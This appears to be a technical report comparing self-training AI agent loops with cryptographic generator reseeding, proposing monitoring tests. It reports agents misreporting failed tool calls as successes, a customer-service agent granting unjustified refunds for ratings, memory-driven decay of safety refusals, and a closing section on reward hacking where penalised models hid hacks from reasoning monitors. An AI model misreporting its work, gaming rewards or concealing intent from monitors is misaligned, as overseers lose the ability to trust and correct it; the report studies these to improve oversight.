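A developer who trains a model on maths problems can hold back some of the answers as a check. When an agent edits files or manages customer accounts, there are seldom known correct answers to check against, and often the only record of how the task went is the one the agent wrote.

The agent carries out a task with tools, such as a program that changes a customer's record. It then writes a summary or a general lesson to its memory, a store of text that is kept after the task ends. When a similar task arrives, software retrieves the closest entries and adds them to the model's input as evidence of what works. Some developers also train the model on runs marked as successful. The tools connect the agent to the outside world, so the loop is not strictly closed. But in later runs the model usually receives only the summary, so when a summary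 is wrong, the input can lack the observation that would have corrected it.

### How a failed tool call becomes a precedent

In an example made up for this report, an agent changes customers' addresses in a database. About one time in ten, the change fails because another program has locked the record.

1. The first customer's record is locked. The tool's report starts with "request received" and ends with "0 records changed".
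2. The agent overlooks the ending, tells the customer that the address is up to date, and writes in its memory that one call to the tool was enough.
3. A second customer asks for the same thing. The software retrieves the note, so the agent makes one call and doesn't read the record back to check it. This change happens to work.
4. After 100 such tasks, the memory contains 100 successes, about ten of them false. The agent condenses them into a rule that one call always works.
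5. The developer trains the model on all 100 runs. Skipping the check is now a habit of the model, and deleting the rule from memory will not remove it.

Unlike AMD's Zen 5 chips, which falsely signalled success, the tool here reported the failure correctly, but the agent's summary left it out. The memory showed a 100 per cent success rate, although the true rate was 90 per cent throughout.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Ruhan Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this kind of cycle "error reproduction". A faulty rule shapes a run, and the agent derives the same rule from the record of that run. Deleting the rule is not enough, because records of the runs it influenced remain in memory.

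They tested agents that wrote guidance for each task and then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it gave a higher success rate in all four comparisons:

| Model | Type of task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household tasks in a text game | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household tasks in a text game | 96.0% | 92.7% |
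| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The stored guidance clearly did harm, but reuse of bad rules could explain that harm without reproduction. The more direct evidence for reproduction is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

### Agents that get worse with experience

Errors in memory can quickly degrade an agent's performance. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) added errors to the initial memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent. Its performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the memory stayed fixed.

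An agent's memory can also become faulty when everything it learns from is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated updates probably caused most of the loss. Some decline is normal when researchers select tasks that a model has just solved.

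A larger experiment varied what the model could do at each update:

| How the memory changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model had external grounding at every step but lost much of the grounding's value by rewriting it. Stronger models had the same problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to 68.

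But memory often helps, so a developer has to count both the tasks it helps an agent solve and those it causes the agent to fail. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. An AI judge traced 52 per cent of these failures to a memory entry that the agent had followed. In one case, a rule stated that a task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The record of the run that had produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule.

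Agents can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. One coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it built up a memory of strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4 per cent afterwards.

In another test, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The rating was real outside feedback, but it measured customer satisfaction, and the agent took it as evidence that the refund was right.

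Tools that agents write for themselves carry similar risks. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar but risky one, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks, either because the new tool was flawed or because they used it without the necessary checks. Tools from outside were no safer. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the copies.

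Safety declined more slowly when models trained on tasks they had made themselves. Shao and colleagues tested models that invent coding tasks and learn by solving them. Every model scored lower on safety after training, with a gradual decline over 200 training steps, even though the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. Running the code can show whether it works, but not whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

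### Agents that learn from one another

In a group of agents, one agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. Chenxu Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group that learns only from itself will drift away from human values. A rare kind of safe behaviour can disappear by chance, as rare texts did in the earlier 100-text example.

The paper's title describes safety as "always vanishing", but the proof supports only the claim that safety tends to vanish. The proof also assumes that behaviour missing from one round's data becomes less likely in the next. The paper's examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined it and wrote doctrine. This could have been play, and Moltbook was not a closed loop, because people set up the agents and could tell them what to post.

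The network theory of Wu, Zhou and Su describes more precisely when a group fails. In one of their simulations, the first of five models learns from real data once and then stays fixed. The second learns from the first, and the other three learn from various members of the group, with one of the three also receiving fresh real data. After 50 rounds, every model's error is less than five times that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

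The researchers then add a single link, so that the first model also learns from the second. These two now learn only from each other. Their errors accumulate and spread to the other three models, including the one that still receives real data. After 50 rounds, the largest error is more than 80 times that of a model trained on real data.

The same change made image generators deteriorate, although the theory does not formally cover them. Nobody has proved a similar result for agents that share written memories. Under the theory, the first model would count as stable even if it had started with a false belief, never changed, and passed that belief to the others.

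### Why origins matter more than statistics

In Wu, Zhou and Su's simulation, all five models start by learning from real data, with or without the extra link, so no statistic of their initial outputs could show which group will fail. A list of which models learn from which others is enough to predict it.

The address example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent uses the same words for the 90 true successes and the ten false ones, so entropy, word variety and every other measure of the text would be the same for both. Linking each note to the tool's report would distinguish the true successes from the false ones.

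Cryptographers can fall back on the designer's knowledge of a noise source. A memory store has no such designer, since the agent writes the entries itself across many tasks. Records of where each entry came from can supply part of the missing knowledge, provided that the software running the tools creates them. Origin labels written by the agent could contain the same mistakes as its summaries.

This report proposes the four tests below. The studies described here offer some evidence for each, but none measured how often such a test would raise a false alarm.

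### Proposed test 1: trace each entry to an observation

Whenever an agent writes to memory, the software would record which tool results and earlier entries were in the model's input. Ruhan Wang and colleagues define a similar record for research purposes, which keeps the identity of a lesson even after someone deletes it. A developer could then calculate

traceable share = entries that lead back to a relevant outside observation / all entries.

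An alarm would sound if the share fell well below the level measured in a period when people had checked the agent's work. The developer should also count the separate observations behind the entries, because 40 entries that all trace back to one run are no better supported than one entry.

This test would find lessons based only on other lessons and show which entries to re-examine after someone discovers a bad rule. It would not catch the false address rule, because every note leads back to a real tool report, including the ten reports of failure. The refund rule would also pass, because it leads back to a real rating.

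WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' memory system, provides some evidence that links are useful. It links each lesson to the raw record of the run behind it and tells the agent to check that record when in doubt. The table compares WikiTrace with the same lessons without links. Spoiled tasks are those the agent failed with memory but had usually solved without it.

| Memory | Average score | Spoiled tasks |
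|---|---|---|
| None (second attempt) | Not given | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The experiment tested the links only in combination with the instruction to use them, so it cannot separate their effects. Lee and colleagues also point out that a link lets an agent check a lesson but does not itself verify the lesson.

### Proposed test 2: check raw tool results

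Health tests examine raw noise because conditioning can hide a fault. An agent's summary can also hide a failed tool call, so a simple program could read each tool report before the agent summarises it and record whether the call succeeded. An alarm would go off if the program's record differed from the agent's too often.

In the address example, the program would detect "0 records changed" on the first task, before the agent could use the failure as a precedent. If a tool falsely reported success, as the Zen 5 chips did, the program would repeat the error. The developer would need an independent check, such as reading the customer's record back from the database. If one in ten updates had failed, reading back 20 randomly chosen records would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one unchanged address.

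Many results are hard for a program to judge, such as whether an email was tactful. The test would also miss a bad lesson drawn from a correct result, which was the main problem in Dylan Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They found that raw records were more useful than rewritten lessons, which is a good reason to keep the records but only indirect evidence for this test.

### Proposed test 3: restart with an empty memory

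A developer could give the same tasks to two copies of an agent, one with its accumulated memory and one with none. Large differences between their conclusions would show which ones depend on the memory. A third copy could rebuild its memory from the same raw records in a different order, and it should reach the same conclusions as the first. NIST's restart tests use the opposite criterion, because a noise source should produce unrelated values after each restart.

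The best evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memories of past success pointed towards a harmful action. In one of them, an agent that remembered reassuring patients advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of 2025 acted unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. The researchers built the cases to be misleading, so ordinary memories would probably have a smaller effect.

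One restart is not enough, because agents vary from run to run even without memory, as the second attempts in Lee and colleagues' experiments showed. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in nine of ten runs without memory and three of ten with it. If memory made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such comparisons.

A difference isn't always a fault, since the agent may have learned something true from its memory. The test would also miss errors that training has moved into the model's weights. After step 5 of the address example, both copies would skip the check, so the developer would have to restart from the earlier weights as well.

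### Proposed test 4: add tasks with known answers

Developers could regularly give the agent probe tasks whose correct outcome they already know, and keep the results out of its memory. Probes can directly measure whether the agent acts correctly, including whether it still refuses harmful requests. Dylan Zhang and colleagues did this when they retested GPT-5.4 on puzzles it had already solved, and Shao and colleagues did it to find the fall in refusals.

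Probes reveal only the faults they trigger. A probe for the address agent would need to include a locked record, since the agent handles unlocked ones correctly. If a fault affects one task in a hundred, 20 randomly chosen probes have an 18 per cent chance of triggering it.

Frequent probes also make a fault easier to trace. Shao and colleagues tested the customer-service agent every ten rounds, so when its safety collapsed at round 60, there were only ten rounds of logs to search for the refund that had started the problem.

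## Reseeding generators and adding fresh data to training loops

When a test shows that a model or agent has gone wrong, the obvious remedy is to add more external grounding to the training loop, such as new human data or measurements. Cryptographers similarly reseed their generators, but they don't wait for a test to fail, because a leaked internal state leaves no trace in the output.

### How a reseed restores a generator

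Suppose an attacker copies the internal state of a DRBG with a security strength of 256 bits and can compute its later output. The generator then mixes in fresh input with 256 bits of min-entropy. Its new state depends on the old state, which the attacker knows, and on the new input, which the attacker has to guess. Any single guess is right with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the stolen copy no longer lets the attacker predict the output. In general, Barker and colleagues require at least s bits of min-entropy from an entropy source to reseed a generator of strength s. A reseed restores the original strength but does not raise it, so a 128-bit generator that takes in another 128 bits still has a strength of 128 bits.

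The main purpose of reseeding a generator is to recover from leaks, including those nobody has noticed. Generators rarely produce enough output to require a reseed. At a billion bits a second, a DRBG would take about 585 years to reach the limit of 2⁶⁴ bits in SP 800-90C.

Prediction resistance, a stricter guarantee, means that someone who knew the generator's earlier state cannot predict its next output. To provide it, the generator must take in at least s bits of min-entropy immediately before producing that output. A generator that reseeds once an hour recovers from a leak within the hour, but until then the attacker can predict everything it produces.

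The four designs in SP 800-90C differ mainly in how they get fresh input:

| Design | Source of its input | Reseeding | Prediction resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBG1 | Another generator, once | Never | Never |
| RBG2 | Its own entropy source | Optional | Available if it can reseed |
| RBG3 | Its own physical entropy source | Has a source at all times | For every output |
| RBGC, root of the tree | An RBG2, an RBG3 or a full-entropy source | Available | Optional |
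| RBGC, rest of the tree | Its parent, or certain other generators in the tree | Available | Never |

An RBG1 receives its only seed over a physically secure channel. If its state leaks, it can never recover. An RBG3 avoids this problem but uses a great deal of entropy. One version combines each output bit of a DRBG with a bit from the entropy source. The other reseeds continually and needs 320 fresh bits to produce 256 bits with full entropy.

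A model that learned from human data once and has since trained on its own output is roughly comparable to an RBG1. A loop that receives some new outside data each round is closer to an RBG2 that reseeds regularly.

### Which input counts

Generators in the lower part of an RBGC tree lack prediction resistance because they reseed from other DRBGs, which the attacker may also have compromised. Barker and colleagues still think reseeding from another DRBG is often a good idea, because a compromised generator recovers if nobody has compromised the DRBG it reseeds from.

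The same reasoning applies to text from another company's model. It can correct mistakes the two models don't share, but if both learned the same false claim, the new text will repeat it.

SP 800-90C also gives two methods for counting entropy when a generator mixes good and doubtful input. Suppose a generator needs 256 bits of entropy and has received 200 from a physical source and an estimated 100 from mouse movements. Method 1 counts only the physical source, so the generator is still 56 bits short, though it may mix in the mouse movements anyway. Method 2 counts both, so the generator has enough. Under either method, engineers can add entropy from different sources only if the sources are independent.

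Method 1 would be a sensible rule for training data. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 10,000 externally grounded documents in each round. The latest batch contains 6,000 records of measurements and program runs, and 20,000 web pages of unknown origin. People probably wrote many of the web pages from first-hand knowledge, but the developer can't tell which. Under Method 1, only the 6,000 records count, so the batch is 4,000 documents short. The independence rule also matters, because ten news sites that copy one report supply only one observation.

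However, the rule is safer in a generator, because the uncounted input does no harm there. Donenfeld explains that Linux passes the processor's random numbers through a hash function, so bad ones add nothing but don't spoil the rest. Training has no such protection, and if the 20,000 web pages are full of errors, they may outweigh the 6,000 good records. A developer therefore needs a limit on uncounted material as well as a quota for counted material.

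### When fresh input comes in small pieces

Reseeding a generator whenever new entropy arrives may never lock out an attacker who already knows the generator's state and can see its output, if each addition is small.

Suppose the generator receives 16 bits of entropy between one output and the next. The attacker tries all 65,536 possible inputs, finds the one that explains the next output, and knows the state again. After 16 rounds, the generator has received 256 bits, but the attacker has needed only about a million guesses. If the generator had collected all 256 bits before mixing them in, the attacker would have faced 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Cryptographers call this problem "premature next" because the output function, called "next", runs before enough entropy has been collected.

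For years, Linux reseeded its random number generator every five minutes, but only if it had credited at least 256 new bits of entropy since the last reseed. The weakness of this method is that it depends on an estimate of how many bits each event adds. In *Security Analysis of Pseudo-Random Number Generators with Input*, Dodis, Pointcheval and colleagues (2013) point out that even approximating the entropy of an arbitrary distribution is computationally hard. They constructed attacks that exploited Linux's estimator and its method of mixing input, and concluded that the generator might fail to recover from a leak of its internal state. They also wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could use these attacks in practice.

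Ts'o defended the estimates, citing a study of real entropy sources that found them fairly accurate and usually too low. Back (2013), replying in */dev/random is not robust*, worried more about a newly installed server that starts with no entropy and then adds it in pieces small enough to guess. An accurate estimate of the total would not help if the server had already used the pieces one at a time.

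The count was also weak because Linux kept a single total for all its sources. Donenfeld warned that one malicious source could therefore supply nearly all the credits. If only 40 of the 256 bits came from honest sources, the attacker would need to guess just those 40 bits.

### Fortuna's pools

Fortuna, a generator that Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier designed in 2003, does not estimate entropy. It spreads incoming events evenly over a set of pools. Pool 0 contributes to every reseed, pool 1 to every second one, pool 2 to every fourth, and pool i to every 2ⁱ-th. The frequently used pools let the generator recover quickly from a compromise when entropy is plentiful. When entropy is scarce, the other pools accumulate it over longer periods, until one holds enough that an attacker cannot guess its contents.

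Suppose there are 32 pools and each receives only 1 bit of entropy between reseeds. An attacker copies the generator's whole state just as the count of reseeds begins. The attacker can guess the contents of pool 0 at every reseed, and of the next few pools whenever they are used. But pool 7 isn't used until the 128th reseed, when it holds 128 bits, so the generator has recovered by then, if not earlier. If entropy arrived ten times as fast, pool 4 would hold 160 bits by the 16th reseed. The same design works in both cases without an estimate of how fast entropy arrives.

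This design wastes entropy. In the slow case, 4,096 bits arrive by the 128th reseed, although 128 would have been enough if the generator had used them at the right time. *How to Eat Your Entropy and Have It Too* (Dodis, Shamir and colleagues, 2014) proves that any design of this kind must waste entropy by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The paper's own version can recover even if an attacker controls how much entropy each input contains. To produce a secure 128-bit key, it needs four times the time it takes for 20 to 30 kilobytes of entropy to arrive. If entropy arrives at a steady rate, 2 to 3 kilobytes are enough. Schneier (2014), in *The Security of the Fortuna PRNG*, welcomed the analysis, which found the original design good but not optimal.

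Spreading events evenly can also fail if the inputs that contain entropy follow the same cycle as the pools. With 32 pools, if only every 32nd event contains entropy, all of it could land in pool 0 and be used too early. Coretti, Dodis and colleagues (2022) prove that the version of Fortuna in Windows 10 is secure if the entropy of the inputs does not vary too much within one round of the pools.

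### Why Linux stopped waiting

In *Is "premature next" a real world rng concern* (April 2022), Donenfeld asked cryptographers and kernel developers whether the attack mattered outside academic papers. An attacker would have to steal the generator's state once, lose access to the machine, and still see enough output to keep guessing, but someone who could steal the state once could probably do it again.

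Heninger, who had led the 2012 scan of weak keys, replied that Linux should add entropy without waiting, because everything the generator produces from a stolen or empty state remains exposed while it saves up input. She added that attacks on badly seeded generators had happened, whereas premature next was hypothetical. Ts'o called the problem mostly academic. Sandy Harris, another participant, thought it was real but doubted that Fortuna was worth the added complexity.

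The following month, Donenfeld's *random: do not pretend to handle premature next security model* (2022) removed the condition. Linux still waits for 256 estimated bits before its first seed, but then reseeds every minute, regardless of what new input has arrived. The source code for Linux 6.19 keeps the same interval. For the first two minutes after start-up, the wait between reseeds is half the time the machine has been running, with a minimum of one second, so a machine that started ten seconds ago will reseed in another five. Donenfeld's reason for the early reseeds is that nobody can be sure which of the input collected during start-up is any good.

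Premature next has no close counterpart in an ordinary training loop, because no attacker is guessing the data. Small amounts of fresh data do help, and under Gilestro's formula ten fresh items per round can maintain most of a loop's diversity. The more useful lesson from generators is that reseeding doesn't have to depend on estimates. Fortuna and the current version of Linux both keep reseeding without measuring the entropy of their inputs, and measuring how much grounding a dataset contains is at least as hard as measuring the entropy of a mouse movement.

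### Self-play that draws on documents

Experiments with self-play, in which a language model learns by answering questions it writes for itself, show that a regular supply of outside material can help. R-Zero, a self-play system, uses no outside data and treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that R-Zero improved at first but deteriorated after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of these answers fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

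SPICE adds documents to a training loop in which one model plays two roles. As the Challenger, the model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As the Reasoner, it has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward is highest, at 1, when the Reasoner gets a question right half the time, and falls to about 0.04 when the Reasoner is always right or always wrong, so the questions get harder as the model improves.

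Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with and without documents. Its average score across maths and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8 per cent to 40.7 per cent without documents and to 43.9 per cent with them. Training without documents therefore produced more than half of the improvement seen with them, which fits the earlier evidence that a closed loop can improve for a while.

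The choice of documents mattered as much as their presence. The table gives average scores for the same model after training on different collections.

| Documents | Maths tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Maths only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Maths documents raised the general score by only 2 points, while general documents raised it by 9. A developer who responded to an alarm about general knowledge by adding more maths would have added plenty of external grounding, but mostly in the wrong subject. SP 800-90C needs no rule about the subject of fresh input, because bits from an entropy source don't have one.

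The experiment also tested questions written by a larger model, which raised the average scores of four small models by 2.6 to 7.7 points. These gains suggest that another model's questions can help, much as a reseed from another DRBG can. SPICE produced larger gains in every case, from 5.7 to 11.9 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grounding, because SPICE also trained its question writer, while the larger model stayed fixed.

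SPICE drew about 82,000 times from a collection of 20,000 documents, or about four times per document on average. Reusing a seed would add no entropy to a generator, but a document can be useful more than once. At step 50, the Challenger used a passage about the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. At step 480, it used the same passage to generate a multi-step reasoning problem about eclipses on another planet. The collection was still fixed, though, so it contained no information about anything that happened after it was compiled.

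### Self-play with a few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of outside data given to a system called R-Few, which also has one model that writes questions and another that answers them. R-Few uses 1 or 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000 examples that the team treats as human data. The question-writing model receives between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random, before it produces anything. The answering model trains on a mixture of the examples and the new questions.

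The table shows average scores over nine tests. They are not comparable with the SPICE averages above, which include two more tests.

| Training | Outside examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

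The larger model, trained on 5 per cent of the examples, did slightly better than General-Reasoner, which used all of them. For the smaller model, using the full collection added another 3.6 points. The right amount of fresh data therefore depends on the model, and a quota that worked for one might be too low for another. A reseed is simpler to plan, because 256 bits of entropy are enough for any generator with 256-bit security strength.

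Human examples also kept the questions varied. Without them, R-Zero's score for variety, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but Yu and colleagues found that this was because the questions were getting much longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. With R-Few, the variety and length of the questions stayed fairly steady.

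### Fixed schedules and alarms

SPICE and R-Few both supply outside material throughout training, whether or not anything seems wrong. A developer could instead save fresh data until a monitor raises an alarm. This would use less data, which matters if people have to write or check every example.

One risk is that a developer stops adding fresh data too soon. An alarm set at 25 on R-Zero's variety score would have gone off during the first 50 steps, and a developer might have begun adding human examples. If the rule was to stop once the score recovered, the longer questions could have raised the score and ended the additions while the problem continued.

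Alarms can also come very late. In another made-up example, a closed loop starts with 10,000 different texts, reproduces them perfectly, and draws a new sample of 10,000 in each round. By the drift formula, overall diversity takes about 1,050 rounds to fall by 10 per cent, and by then only about 19 of the original texts are left. A developer who had kept the originals could restore most of them by adding one large batch, but every model trained in the meantime would have been missing material. A developer who had deleted the originals could not repair the loop.

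Zhang's experiment is the closest to a direct comparison. A constant mixture did slightly better than the entropy regulator, but Zhang did not test a sudden change in data quality, where an alarm should be most useful.

Cryptographic practice favours schedules too. Linux reseeds every minute without checking whether the generator needs it. It also reseeds immediately after certain events, such as when someone starts a copy of a virtual machine. A failed health test does not trigger a reseed, because it means the entropy source has broken and more of its output would not help.

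The same distinction applies to training loops. If a model has lost variety but its outside data are sound, adding more of those data may help. If the data supplier has started selling model-written text as human work, buying more from it will make the problem worse. Developers should therefore check the outside data before adding more.

A reasonable plan would be to add a fixed minimum of fresh data in every round, and more after an alarm or a known event, such as a new data supplier or a new reward model. The minimum protects against faults that no test was designed to find. It would also be wise to keep some fresh data out of training altogether, because examples that a model has already trained on are a poor test of what it knows. Fortuna also holds back input, but it does so to prevent anyone from guessing it.

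### Weights that keep the past

A single reseed makes knowing a generator's old state useless to an attacker, even though that state is still part of the calculation. Fresh data does not cancel a model's earlier training in this way, because each update starts from the weights that the earlier training produced.

A simple example, made up for this report, shows how slow the repair can be. Suppose a tenth of each round's data is correct outside data, the rest repeats the current model's outputs, and the next model fits the mixture exactly. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90 per cent of the original error. With 1 per cent outside data, it takes about 230 rounds.

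Real models may recover faster or slower, but carrying old weights forward did heavy damage in the SIGMA study. Zhang's most damaged models needed a large amount of original data to catch up with the others.

It may therefore be quicker to return to an earlier checkpoint and add the fresh data there, as Tang and colleagues did when they went back to step 20 and changed the training settings. The change of settings matters because a training run restored from a checkpoint is likely to repeat itself if it gets the same data and settings as before, like a virtual machine copied from a snapshot.

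The developer also has to choose a checkpoint from before the damage began, which may be long before the alarm. To limit storage, the developer could keep eleven checkpoints, from roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 rounds ago. If an alarm sounded 100 rounds after a fault began, the checkpoint from about 128 rounds ago would predate the fault, and the developer would have to repeat only about 28 rounds of good training in addition to the 100 bad ones.

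Linux overwrites its random number generator's key at each reseed and whenever the generator produces output, so that someone who breaks into the machine today cannot work out earlier random numbers. Erasing past states makes a generator safer, but a developer who deletes every old checkpoint may have no sound version of the model to return to.

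## Tests under optimisation pressure and attack

Most of the tests described so far depend on faults, such as an overheating circuit, not adapting to pass them. Their error rates hold only if no person or training process is pushing the readings back towards normal.

Cryptographers partly drop this assumption. SP 800-90B calls for designers to list failures an attacker might cause and to protect the noise source from outside influence as far as possible. It also requires the testing laboratory to collect the raw samples itself, watch the designer collect them, or obtain a signed statement that the designer followed a written procedure. Yet Sönmez Turan and colleagues state that their testing approach assumes the designer has made a "good-faith effort". In the two cases below, someone acting in bad faith could have defeated the tests.

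### A chip that passed its tests

Becker (2013) described how to sabotage the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Someone involved in manufacturing could alter a few transistors so that parts of the circuit always produced the same value. In the altered design, 224 of the generator's 256 state bits were constant, so the output depended on only 32 random bits.

An attacker testing a billion values a second could try every 32-bit value in about four seconds. But the altered generator's output still passed NIST's suite of randomness tests. According to the researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, this is because the generator processes its state with AES, a strong encryption algorithm, before producing output. The altered design also passed the chip's built-in self-test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan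 that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. Tests of the raw noise would have found nothing wrong either, because the noise source still worked and the alteration affected a later stage.

Visually inspecting the chip would not have helped much. Schneier points out in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* that the change adds no circuits, leaves the layout unchanged, and is not detected by optical inspection.

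A test designed for this fault could find it. The altered generator can produce only about 4.3 billion different 128-bit blocks. If an engineer restarted it repeatedly and recorded the first block each time, they would have an even chance of seeing a repeat after about 77,000 restarts, whereas a healthy generator would practically never repeat a block. NIST's test of 1,000 restarts would miss the fault because it samples the raw noise. The engineer would have to suspect this kind of fault before running the longer test.

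The sabotage was a demonstration, and Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that nobody had yet reported a malicious hardware change of this kind in practice.

### A generator with a hidden key

Dual EC was one of the algorithms in the first version of SP 800-90A, published in 2006. Its two public constants, P and Q, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output.

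The real algorithm used points on an elliptic curve, but a simplified example, made up for this report, can use remainders after division by 23. At each step, a generator in state s outputs the remainder of Qˢ and takes the remainder of Pˢ as its next state. Suppose the designer picked Q = 5 and a secret number d = 6, then published P = 8, the remainder of 5⁶. Because P is Q to the power d,

Pˢ = (Qᵈ)ˢ = (Qˢ)ᵈ.

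Anyone who knows d can therefore raise an output to the power d to get the next state. If the state is 3, the output is 10, the remainder of 5³, and the next state is 6, the remainder of 8³. An attacker who knows that d is 6 and sees only the output 10 can compute 10⁶, whose remainder is also 6, and so predict that the next output will be 8.

With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trial and error. Nobody has published a feasible way to find it for the curve in the standard. The real algorithm also dropped 16 bits from each output, so an attacker who knew d would have had to try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits.

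Cryptographers had noticed a slight bias in Dual EC's output by 2006, but they could not tell from it whether anyone held the secret value d. A perfect noise source would not have helped, because an attacker who held d could recover the generator's state from its output, however unpredictable the seed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planned this weakness, and NIST later removed the algorithm from its standard.

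The useful evidence in this case was how the constants were chosen. If the designers had derived P and Q by a public procedure that left them no choice, outsiders could have repeated it and confirmed that nobody had picked the constants to fit a secret number. SP 800-90B similarly requires designers to supply samples from a noise source and explain where its unpredictability comes from. A developer of a training loop would also need to know who produced the data, who wrote the reward and who could have changed either.

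### When training rewards the reading

Training can defeat a test even without an attacker. If a developer rewards entropy or variety, the reading will tend to look healthy even when the loop is unhealthy.

Suppose one training run in ten is failing, and entropy stays above the alarm threshold in 95 per cent of healthy runs and 20 per cent of failing ones. A run that passes the test then has about a 2 per cent chance of being a failing one. Suppose the developer then adds a reward for entropy, and 95 per cent of both kinds now pass. A run that passes now has a 10 per cent chance of being a failing one, the same as if there were no test.

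Selecting data can have the same effect as a reward. The earlier experiment kept the 40 documents with the highest estimated entropy, so a higher estimate in later generations was to be expected. The increase in distinct three-word sequences was better evidence of variety because the researchers had not selected documents by that count, although the two measures overlap.

Developers may still want to control entropy, because an entropy bonus can help a model keep exploring even if the reading stops being evidence of anything else. A fall in the reading also remains useful as a warning, because if entropy drops despite a reward for keeping it high, something is probably wrong.

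A reward also weakens a measure less when the measure closely matches what the developer wants. Even after millions of rewarded attempts, a sound proof checker's verdict is still good evidence that a proof is valid, because a model can earn the reward only by writing a valid proof. Entropy is much more loosely connected to grounding.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

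| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the features in the first row track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

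Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The direction of the effect fits an earlier OpenAI finding, described by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that models under enough optimisation pressure learn to hide their intent in their written reasoning.

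### Keeping some measures out of training

As a remedy, thezvi recommends training only on a model's final output and never on the technique used to detect misbehaviour. In a loop that trains a model on its own text, a developer might reward varied wording but use accuracy on a private set of questions only for monitoring. Training could still change that accuracy as a side effect, but would not optimise it directly.

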